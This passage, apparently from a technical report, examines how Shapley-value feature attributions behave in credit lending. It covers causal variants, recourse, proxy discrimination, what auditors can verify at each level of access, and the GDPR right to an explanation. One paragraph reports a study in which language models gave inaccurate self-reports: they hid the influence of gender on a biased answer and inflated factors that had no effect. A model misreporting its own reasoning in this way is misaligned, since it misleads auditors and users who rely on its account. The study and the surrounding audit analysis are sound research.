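For the refused applicant in the loan example, deleting the debt from her record lowers the score from 60 to 20 and reverses the refusal. Her Shapley value for debt is only 25, because it averages that 40-point drop with the 10 points that debt adds for someone with no missed payment. So a Shapley value does not exactly measure even how much the score would change if an input changed.

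Now suppose she lost her job last spring and, as a result, lived on credit and missed a payment. If she had kept the job, she would have scored 0, so the job loss accounts for all 60 points. But it gets no attribution, because the lender's model has no input for it. The list of attributions therefore omits the answer to the origin question, however accurately the software computes them.

She also can't tell from the origin what to do. A new job today would not remove the missed payment from her file. It would help only if her wages let her pay off the debt, which would bring her down to 20.

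### The marginal rule as an intervention on the inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, gave the main causal argument for the marginal rule, which rests on the distinction between observing a value and setting it. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have lost their jobs, and all of these have high debt and a missed payment, while the other half have neither. The average score is 30. Applicants with high debt average 60, but they all missed a payment too. If someone enters "high debt" in every record and changes nothing else, half of the records score 60 and half score 10, for an average of 35. The observed average of 60 therefore mixes the effect of debt with the effect of the missed payment.

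The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a value is the do-operator, so $do(X = x)$ means that someone fixes $X$ at $x$. Janzing and colleagues formally distinguish a person's real features from the numbers that the software receives. The two normally coincide, but anyone with access can type in a different number, and typing one number leaves the others as they were. The remaining inputs therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

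$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output, and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The derivation needs only the causal fact that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any model by construction. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the conditional rule in SHAP's original definition was a conceptual mistake, and that software which used the marginal rule only as an approximation to it was computing the right quantity.

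They also note that the argument concerns the causal system inside the computer and leaves open how the features affect one another outside it. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that this leaves out what people usually want from an explanation. By construction, marginal Shapley values include only direct effects, so a root cause that acts only through other features receives no attribution.

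One example is a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal scores explain both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature, but they leave out that 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December.

The two sides disagree about what is being explained, not about the mathematics. The argument of Janzing and colleagues is enough to support an auditor's claim that a model relied on an input, without any theory of how borrowers get into debt. It does not justify claims about why a particular applicant is in debt, or what would happen if the applicant tried to get out of it.

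### Asymmetric and causal Shapley values

Two modifications of the Shapley value try to bring the outside world in. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the averaging over orders. An ordinary Shapley value gives all orders equal weight. An asymmetric one gives them weights $w(\pi)$:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(S_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(S_\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $S_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$, and the value function is the conditional one. To give credit to root causes, the user puts weight only on orders in which known causes come before their effects. The scores still add up to the same total, but two features that carry the same information no longer have to share credit equally.

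Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census records to predict incomes above $50,000. To compute asymmetric Shapley values, they placed age, sex, native country and race ahead of the eight remaining features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small Shapley value but the largest asymmetric value, because it predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, on which the network relied. The asymmetric value indicates how much of the network's behaviour someone could predict from sex alone, but little about how the network would respond if the sex column were edited.

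Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead and keep the equal weights:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

This equation looks like Janzing and colleagues', but here the do-operator acts on the person and not on the software's inputs, so setting a feature also changes whatever that feature causes. Heskes and colleagues split each feature's contribution into a direct effect, which is the change in the prediction when the distribution of the other absent features is held fixed, and an indirect effect, which is the change caused by the shift in that distribution.

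The table shows all four kinds of score for the refused applicant, with an added column for job loss, which the model does not use. It uses the background described above, which has an average score of 30, so there are 30 points to divide. The causal and asymmetric scores are shown under two different assumptions about how the three features are related.

| Type of score | Job loss | Debt | Missed payment |
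|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Conditional | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Causal, if job loss caused the other two | 17.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Causal, if debt caused the other two | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Asymmetric, if job loss caused the other two | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, if debt caused the other two | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Every row uses the same model and data, but the attribution to job loss ranges from 0 to all 30 points. Under the causal rule, changing only the causal story lowers it from 17.5 to 0.

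Heskes and colleagues show that asymmetric Shapley values can change abruptly when the user adds a causal link of zero strength. Take a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two unrelated yes/no features is present. Both features score 1/4 when the output is 1. If the user declares that one feature precedes the other, the first scores 0 and the second 1/2, although nothing about the features has changed. Asymmetric values also cannot distinguish features that influence each other from features that share a hidden cause. Causal Shapley values handle both cases, but only because the user supplies more information.

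### Who vouches for the causal graph

That information takes the form of a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Heskes and colleagues accept a partial graph, in which the user sorts features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and says for each group whether its members are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. For the bike data they put the long-term trend first, then season, then the weather variables. They admit they could not represent how the weather variables affect each other.

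Data alone cannot determine the causal graph. Heskes and colleagues show this with four graphs over two features that all produce identical data. The model uses only the second feature. If the first feature causes the second, or the two influence each other, the causal rule gives the first some of the credit. If the second causes the first, or an unrecorded factor causes both, the first gets zero.

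Newer work makes the scores easier to compute without removing this dependence. *shapr* (2025), an R and Python package, offers asymmetric and causal Shapley values, but the user has to specify the ordering and any confounding. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) reports that both marginal and conditional scores misrepresent the process that generated its data, but the example is synthetic and the researchers knew its graph. *Causal SHAP* (2025) obtains the graph from the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of independence in the data. Two correlated features on their own have no such pattern, so the algorithm cannot determine which one is the cause. Frye and colleagues had already warned that the performance of such discovery methods varies greatly.

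In an audit, someone has to verify the arrows in the causal graph. Frye and colleagues say a domain expert should check any causal information before it is used, because incorrect relationships would cancel the benefit. The lender's staff know best how the data columns were produced, but they have an interest in a graph that makes the model look harmless. The auditor is more independent but usually knows less about household finance. The lender could reasonably document a reason for each arrow, an outside expert could identify the alternatives she cannot rule out, and the auditor could compute the scores under all of them. If the score for job loss ranges from 0 to 17.5 across these graphs, the auditor should report the range instead of a single score.

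Nothing in a loan file can cause an applicant's age, so age can go first in the causal order without much argument. The order of debt, job loss and missed payments is much harder to defend, and it may differ between applicants.

### Why attributions do not identify effective changes

Recourse is a change that a person could make to obtain a different decision. It belongs to the action question, and attributions are a poor guide to it even if we ignore side effects. The refused applicant's largest score, 35, is for the missed payment, which she can't undo. She can still pay off the debt, which ranks lower.

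A feature can have a large attribution score even when changing it would not improve the outcome. Kumar and colleagues use the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, with $x$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. A person at $x = 1$ gets the maximum output of 2, while the average output is 0. Her attribution is therefore 2, but any change in $x$ would lower her output. The guessing theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also applies to recourse that involves changes beyond those near the record.

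*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) describes two ways feature attributions can fail in lending. They can rank an unchangeable feature first when changing another feature could get the applicant approved, and they can highlight features for people whom no feasible change would get approved. To apply the remedy, a lender must first write down constraints on the features, for example that age is fixed or that the number of late payments is a whole number from 0 to 12.

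Some evidence supports the scores. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tested whether changing only one of the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest could reverse a decision. Higher-ranked features generally did so more often. The top feature did relatively well on LendingClub, but on German Credit, which has 20 features, looking only at the top few was of limited use. A ranking is therefore a fair hint about which features to try changing, but the auditor still has to run the model to see whether a change reverses the decision.

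*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, 2020) proposes dropping the weights and defining an explanation as a set of inputs such that changing all of them reverses the decision but changing only some of them does not. The refused applicant has two such explanations, the debt alone and the missed payment alone, which are more useful to her than the weights of 25 and 35.

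*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Dervovic and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Shapley weights but chooses the background data to suit the purpose, using information about which inputs would have had a different outcome. If the background is one applicant with the missed payment but no debt, our applicant's debt scores 40, which is exactly the effect of removing it. If the background also includes, in equal proportion, an applicant with debt but no missed payment, her debt scores 20 and her missed payment 25, and neither score is the effect of any change she could make.

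All of these methods treat inputs as numbers that someone can edit one at a time. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show that this can overstate how much a person has to change. In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank scores $200,000. If only one input changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people in her position save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to her balance, and she qualifies because $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is $225,000.

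If the average applicant also earned $75,000, her salary would get a marginal Shapley value of zero, and the attribution would not show this option at all.

Following a recommendation can also fail because changing one feature changes others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera describe farmers who move a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better yield at higher altitude. The move also lowers the temperature by about one degree per 100 metres, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features listed in a recommended profile generally produces that profile if and only if those features affect no others. Their result concerns counterfactual explanations, which provide a nearby record with a better outcome. Attributions are a weaker basis for recommendations because they don't provide such a record.

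*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) shows that applicants who follow a recommendation may still be rejected, because their actions affect the conditions under which the lender later decides. It advises lenders against standard counterfactual and causal recourse and favors recommendations that improve the outcome itself, such as the chance of repaying. These recommendations can stay valid in a broad range of situations.

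### Recourse and robustness cannot always go together

The audits of stability in the previous section favour explanations that change little between similar people. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that this can conflict with recourse. They read an attribution as a direction in which to move. A person at $x$ can reach any point within a distance $\delta$, and some of those points $y$ improve the output enough to satisfy her. The method is recourse sensitive if, whenever such a point exists,

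$$\phi_f(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some satisfactory } y.$$

Recourse sensitivity is a lenient requirement, because the scores only have to give some workable direction, and their size doesn't matter. A robust attribution method here is a continuous one, whose scores never jump between neighbouring records. By the theorem, for every reachable distance and every reasonable way of measuring improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and robust.

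A one-dimensional example shows the idea of the proof. Let the output be $x^2$, and suppose people can move $x$ by at most 2 and need the output to rise by at least 1. Someone at $x = -1$ has to move down, because moving up takes her at most to $x = 1$, where the output is the same as before. Someone at $x = 1$ has to move up. The score must therefore be negative at −1 and positive at 1, and if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere between them. A score of zero gives no direction, even though everyone between −1 and 1 has at least one move that works, and anyone from −0.75 to 0.75 can move either way.

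Fokkema and colleagues also give an image example, in which a model accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For a rejected photo in which the two were about equally bright, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel the same large positive score. Darkening only the background would get the photo accepted, but brightening or darkening the whole picture would not.

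Simple models can avoid the conflict in the theorem. If the approved region is convex, meaning that everything on a straight line between two approved records is also approved, the shortest route to approval varies smoothly. Scorecards with a cutoff on a weighted sum of continuous features have convex approved regions. The conflict also doesn't arise in the same form for yes/no features, because they have no neighbouring values.

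The theorem shows that no explanation method can both guide applicants and pass a stability test for every model. It does not refute SHAP as a way of dividing a score among features, because a Shapley value need not be read as advice on what to change. When guidance and stability conflict, Fokkema and colleagues give priority to guidance, which seems right for a letter to a refused applicant. They also suggest listing several options at once, so that two similar applicants can receive nearly the same list even if the easiest option differs between them.

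### Why a zero does not clear a model of discrimination

An auditor who looks for discrimination usually starts with the attribution score of the protected trait. If the trait is not an input to the model, it has no score, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the standard point that the remaining features can still carry the information. If the trait is an input, its score can be zero because everyone in the background dataset shares the trait, or because its effects cancel out. Probably the most common case is that the zero is faithful because the model ignores the trait, but the model relies on a proxy for it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, calls this correlation laundering.

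In *FairLint-DL*, Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026) used their tool to train a neural network on the Adult Income data and score its inputs with SHAP. Race had an importance of 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education. Yet the network predicted high income for one racial group at only 0.564 times the rate for the other, well below the four-fifths that US authorities use as a rule of thumb in employment cases. They suggest that race acts through correlated features.

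The contrast is striking but limited as evidence. The tool forms two racial groups by splitting a numerical code at zero, a method its developers concede does not suit traits with several categories. The network is also the tool's own and is not used in practice. A gap between groups does not by itself show how it arose or whether it is unlawful.

A non-zero score proves just as little. The conditional rule gives credit to traits that the model does not take as input, and under the causal rule the credit depends on the causal graph. In the example of the district that is a perfect proxy for a protected group, the causal rule gives group membership a score of 0.25 if membership determines where people live, and 0 if a third factor determines both membership and residence.

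Caraker and colleagues go further and call a proxy audit of a single model a coin flip. Their theorem shows that when a proxy and a legitimate feature are strongly correlated and about equally important, which one ranks higher depends on the training seed. They infer that the audit's finding does not reflect the model's actual reliance on the trait. That inference is too strong for an audit of the deployed model, because whether that model relies on the proxy does not depend on what another seed would have produced.

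### Paired tests and causal tests

The most direct alternative is a paired test, in which the auditor copies a person's record, changes only the protected trait, and runs the model on both versions. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines bias as different decisions for two people who differ only in the protected trait. For a yes/no trait, the test is complete for that person and needs no background data, averaging or causal graph.

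The summary statistic matters, however. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari vary age, race, sex and native country together, average the predicted probabilities over all the variants, and report the entropy of that average, a measure of its uncertainty. They classify 96% of 500 people in the Adult data as victims of discrimination because this entropy exceeds 0.1 bits. But a model that ignored all four traits and gave someone a 70% probability of high income would have an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the formula as they give it cannot separate discrimination from ordinary uncertainty.

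The other paired measure, the lowest probability among a person's variants divided by the highest, is sounder. On Adult, this ratio averaged 0.58 and was below 0.8 for 70% of people. On German Credit, it averaged 0.94 and was below 0.8 for only 3.5% of applicants, although the entropy measure had flagged all of them. The Adult ratios also combine four traits, including age, which SHAP ranked second, so they don't isolate the contribution of race.

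A paired test cannot detect discrimination through proxies if the model does not take the protected trait as an input, because changing the trait then has no effect on the output. To detect such discrimination, the auditor also has to change the proxies, which requires knowing which features would have been different for a member of another group. In its worked audit, *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* switches gender together with a proxy for it. The result depends on which features the auditor treats as proxies, just as a causal score depends on its causal graph.

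A causal test also lets the auditor treat some of the routes by which an attribute affects a decision as acceptable. Frye and colleagues simulated college admissions in which 62% of men and 38% of women got in, but only because women mostly applied to the more competitive department. In a second simulation, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and the rates were nearly the same, at 64% and 36%. When department came before gender in the feature ordering, gender's asymmetric Shapley value was close to zero for the network trained on the first dataset and clearly above zero for the network trained on the second.

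In this experiment, a plain paired test should also separate the two networks, because both took gender as an input and only the second had a reason to use it once department was known. The causal version is worth the extra effort when gender is not an input. It requires the auditor to decide that choice of department is an acceptable route for gender's influence, and no calculation can settle that. An auditor who put gender first would attribute the gap in the first dataset to gender.

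Attributions can still help an auditor who compares two models. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, define direct discrimination as a direct causal effect of the protected trait on decisions, and induced discrimination as a change in the influence of other features associated with the trait. For example, a model that includes the protected group might give an applicant's district 5 points, and retraining without the group might raise this to 30. The second model has no score for the group and passes every paired test on it, but the extra 25 points for the district reflect the trait the lender removed. Using SHAP and a measure of direct effects, Grabowicz and colleagues found that leading methods for training fair models can themselves induce discrimination. An auditor can look for it only if the lender provides the model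 that includes the trait or lets her train it.

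## Checking and using an attribution that someone else supplies

An auditor who can run the model can test many claims about it herself, but many people who rely on attributions cannot. A refused applicant gets a letter, a bank that buys a credit model gets the vendor's report, and an outside auditor may get a spreadsheet of scores the lender computed. They need to know whether the attributions are right and whether having them leads to better decisions.

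### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get, as does a company building a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to contest the refusal, so the bank has a reason to prefer an explanation that gives her no grounds for doing so.

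The bank can get such an explanation without lying, because it picks the attribution method, the settings, the background data and the model itself, and it can usually defend several options for each. In the loan example, changing only the background data moved the applicant's score for debt between 0 and 40. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues compared a linear regression with a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions, and the SHAP scores differed even for a patient on whom the two models agreed. Suppliers can also make attributions misleading on purpose.

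Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner cannot overrule the bank's choices because there is no agreed right answer. They compare the problem to clustering, where two groupings of the same data can both be reasonable and neither is "more correct". An examiner can reject a method that ignores the model, but she has no general reason to prefer one sensible method over another.

This argument is convincing when the bank makes its choices after seeing the results. It is less convincing if a supervisor fixes the value function and background records in advance, because each exact score then has only one correct value and the auditor can call any other value an error. But the bank would still choose the model, and the diabetes example shows how much freedom that leaves.

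The argument also depends on who receives the explanation. Bordt and colleagues note that people trust a human expert's explanations partly because they can test them over time, which gives the expert a reason to be accurate. A bank therefore has more reason to be accurate with a supervisor it faces every year than with an applicant it writes to once.

They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's attributions and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on records she chooses. This fits the earlier result that a few direct queries work better than a SHAP score for answering a question about one feature. But testing takes many more queries when many features change together, so an auditor may be tempted to use the supplied scores to decide where to look.

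Zhang and colleagues had language models report what influenced their own answers. One question described a job interview in which Helen did badly on the mathematics and John did well, and asked who was good at maths. The model answered John. Its answer depended on gender, qualifications and the framing of the question, but it reported zero importance for gender and qualifications and inflated the importance of two factors that had no effect. An auditor who checked only the factors with high scores would have missed both omissions. On another question, a different model correctly named the two paragraphs that its answer depended on. These are self-reports, not SHAP scores, but an auditor checking a lender's list should likewise use some queries to test features that the list ranks near zero.

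### Checking explanations against past decisions

Auditors often cannot query the model. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied what an auditor can then verify from a collection of past cases, each with its decision and explanation, such as those a consumer group might gather from applicants.

In their framework, an explanation consists of a region $R_x$ around the person and a simple rule $g_x$ that is supposed to reproduce the model's decisions inside it. For example, a letter might say that the lender refuses everyone with a missed payment and a debt between £9,000 and £11,000. The error of the explanation is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model $f$ disagree:

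$$\ell(x) = \Pr\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The auditor sets a tolerance $\gamma$, say 10%, and estimates how many of the explanations have an error above it.

She can test a letter only against other applicants who fall inside its region. If the region in the example contains one applicant in 1,000, then 10,000 collected cases include about ten of them. If the rule is wrong for 10% of the people there, there is still a 35% chance that all ten will agree with it. With thirty such applicants that chance falls to 4%, but finding thirty takes about 30,000 cases.

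Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With too few cases, whatever procedure the auditor uses, some model and set of explanations will make her estimate wrong at least a third of the time. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a sufficient number is

$$n \approx \frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

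where $\epsilon_1$ is the relative error she accepts in $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ is the error she accepts in the share of bad explanations.

The two bounds are too far apart to predict how many cases a particular audit needs. If the smallest region holds one person in a million, $\gamma$ is 10% and both accepted errors are 1%, the upper bound's formula gives about a trillion cases. The lower bound, with the constants in the proof, rules out only audits with fewer than about 130 cases. The theorems do establish that checking gets harder as the regions shrink.

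Suppliers have an incentive to use small regions because a simple rule fits a complicated model better there. In the extreme case, the region contains only the applicant. The explanation is then never wrong, but it reveals nothing beyond the decision about her and can't be tested on any other case.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where good explanations have to be this local. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a straight boundary inside a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That is about one person in 20,000 with ten features and one in 1.2 billion with twenty. They designed the example to be difficult, and a credit model with a nearly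 straight boundary would allow much larger regions. They accept that Anchors, which reports a range of values within which the decision mostly stays the same, can give checkable explanations for tables with few columns. For images, they expect the regions to be extremely small.

The result assumes that the cases are a random sample of the population. An auditor who can submit her own records can place thirty in a region of any size, provided that she can invent realistic ones. The result also assumes that the explanation comes with a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude SHAP from their framework because a list of Shapley values has no region. Without one, an auditor cannot check the list against other applicants' cases. The explanation cards described earlier add a region, and its size would then limit how well past cases could test the card.

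### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs. White-box access adds the model's internals, such as weights and gradients. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, including code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. For attributions, it is useful to treat access to the background records and seeds as a separate level.

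| What the auditor has | What she can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions and their attributions | Whether similar applicants got similar decisions and reasons | Whether the scores match the model |
| Query access | The output for any record, and her own Shapley estimates with her own background data | Whether the supplier computed its scores as it claims |
| Query access, background records, settings and seeds | The supplier's scores, by recomputing them, and their sensitivity to a different background | Which columns the program reads |
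| Model file and code | Every split in a tree model, and any use of a prohibited column | Why the developer preferred this model to equally accurate ones |
| Training data and development records as well | Proxies, retrained models and rejected models | Circumstances that nobody recorded |

Moving from the second row to the third takes the supplier little work, since it only has to hand over the records needed to repeat the computation. It lets the auditor distinguish an error in the supplier's calculation from a disagreement about the background. But recomputing one applicant's scores can take about 100,000 model runs, which a vendor's query limit could rule out.

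*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the specific system and not only its documentation, and that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That guarantee holds only if the queries reach the model that makes the real decisions, which an auditor can test by resubmitting a sample of past applications and comparing the outputs with the lender's records.

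Cryptography makes it possible to check a computation without seeing the model. In *ExpProof* (2025), a bank commits to a fixed set of model weights, which stay secret. For each applicant, it then supplies the prediction, a LIME-style explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify that both came from the committed weights and the agreed settings. This would show whether the bank followed the procedure but not whether the procedure was a good choice, so a correctly computed but misleading attribution would pass.

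### Whether attributions improve decisions

Correct attribution scores help a reviewer only if she can use them. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes the requirement that an explanation accurately reflect the model from the requirement that this accuracy improve a person's understanding.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Shapley values help people judge individual cases. The study used five datasets on credit, income, maternal health and card fraud, with a logistic regression and a gradient boosting model for each. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews. In each review, they saw the model's risk score and the case data. Most reviews also showed a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short reasons derived from them, while control reviews had no explanation.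 The values came from one of eight variants that differed only in how they filled in absent features.

Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear. The table shows odds ratios, adjusted for case difficulty and reviewer experience. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means better odds than without an explanation. For clarity, it means better odds than for the average explanation.

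| How the variant fills in absent features | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| Averages | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniformly random values | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal rule | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Marginal rule, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional rule | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Records that get a different decision | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
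| Records with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

No variant reliably changed accuracy. Confidence rose most with the conditional rule, the different-decision records and the averages. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the share of cases in which a reviewer reports strong confidence from 50% to about 61%. The paper's summary says that explanations consistently increased confidence, but the marginal rule's odds ratio of 1.11 could be due to chance.

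The study did not show a gain in accuracy, but its estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful improvement or a modest loss. The 3,735 reviews covered nine conditions, or about 415 each if they were evenly spread. For the best variant, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.81 to 1.74. For a reviewer who is right 80% of the time without help, that corresponds to an accuracy between 76% and 87% with help.

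The rise in confidence is harder to dismiss, partly because the researchers approximated the scores. To make every variant equally fast, they trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. For most variants, the network's top feature matched the properly computed one in 80% to 90% of cases, but the rate was 63% for the conditional rule and 53% for the different-decision records. These two were among the three variants that raised confidence the most, yet they often put the wrong feature first, even by their own definitions.

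Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also found that none of the usual computed measures of explanation quality, such as removal tests, was positively associated with clarity or confidence. A vendor's good result on a removal test is therefore no evidence that its explanations help staff.

Explanations can also affect how reviewers treat a biased model. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) added each applicant's gender or university to loan records from the lending site Prosper, then trained a deliberately biased model on them. One version penalised women directly, and the other penalised graduates of women's colleges. Participants judged ten applicants with the model's prediction in view, and some also saw how much each feature contributed to it.

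The contributions helped people notice the bias when gender was on the list, but not when university was a proxy for it. In both versions, people who saw contributions accepted more of the biased predictions, even when they had recognised the unfairness. In the university version, participants noticed the problem and predicted success for more women after being told about the bias and which universities were associated with women, a fact about the data that no attribution contains.

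### Faults that the reviewer does not know about

Auditors also look for problems that nobody has suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built networks with a known fault and tested whether explanations revealed it. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same mark to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

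On images that contained the tag, the heatmaps did highlight it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to an ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 is identical and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. But heatmaps for healthy networks, which did not use the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. The methods did poorly on the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

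A reviewer who does not know about the tag may have only images without it. On such hand X-rays, the heatmaps of faulty and healthy networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but a reviewer in an audit has no healthy copy of the network to compare with.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who received neither explanations nor a warning about possible faults gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, also without a warning, gave it a 3, the neutral midpoint. The heatmaps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for participants to clearly reject the classifier. Among participants who had been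 warned, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad and fell to 2 only with TCAV, a method that measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc methods may be effective at finding unknown faults. The two papers differ over how to measure whether an explanation contains a sign of the fault. Even a measurable sign is of limited use if the reader doesn't recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models and did not test SHAP, so their figures do not transfer to credit scoring. Tables have one advantage, which is that every column has a name, so a reviewer may notice an odd one at the top of the list. However, the university experiment suggests that she may not notice a column that is a disguised proxy.

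### Where explanations did help

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) found that heatmaps helped people working with an AI in two randomised experiments. In a Siemens factory, workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, with about ten seconds for each. Some saw only the AI's quality score, while others also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. The heatmap improved performance by 7.7 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 12.0). Among radiologists who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, it improved performance by 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3).

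These heatmaps showed people where to look, and the experts could see for themselves whether the board was missing a component. A fraud analyst who learns that the transaction amount added 0.2 to a risk score has no similar way to confirm it. The factory AI also had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and faultless boards) of 95.6%. With an AI that accurate, a heatmap can improve results simply by leading workers to follow the AI more often. In the loan experiment, following the AI more often made decisions less fair.

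Better decisions by people who use an attribution do not prove that it is faithful. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deception in texts with an AI's help. LIME highlights improved their accuracy, but so did highlights on random words. In a second experiment, where people judged whether texts were positive or negative, explanations helped little because they added hardly anything to what people could already work out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of clinical studies, found both positive and negative effects of explainability.

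A lender that claims its attributions help staff can test the claim with the factory design. It would give staff past applications with known outcomes, show the attributions to a random half, and include enough cases where the model was wrong to see whether staff overrule it. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 80% to 85% correct, the lender needs about 900 reviews in each group, and more if a few people do all the reviewing.

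## What laws and supervisors require of an explanation

A refused applicant can demand an explanation only if a rule entitles her to one, and the wording of that rule determines how good the explanation must be. Courts and regulators can enforce some of these rules against a lender. Others are guidance, which describes good practice without creating a legal duty. None of the rules below prescribes SHAP or any other attribution method, or sets a numerical limit on how far an explanation may depart from the model. But the main enforceable rules, in the EU and the United States, do require accuracy, and an attribution can fail to meet that requirement in several ways.

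### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from significant decisions that a computer makes alone, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person facing such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main authority on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds courts throughout the EU.

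The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the company had reached that result, it gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received contradicted the assessment by showing very good credit standing.

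The Court held that she has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let her understand which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation is enough. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complex.

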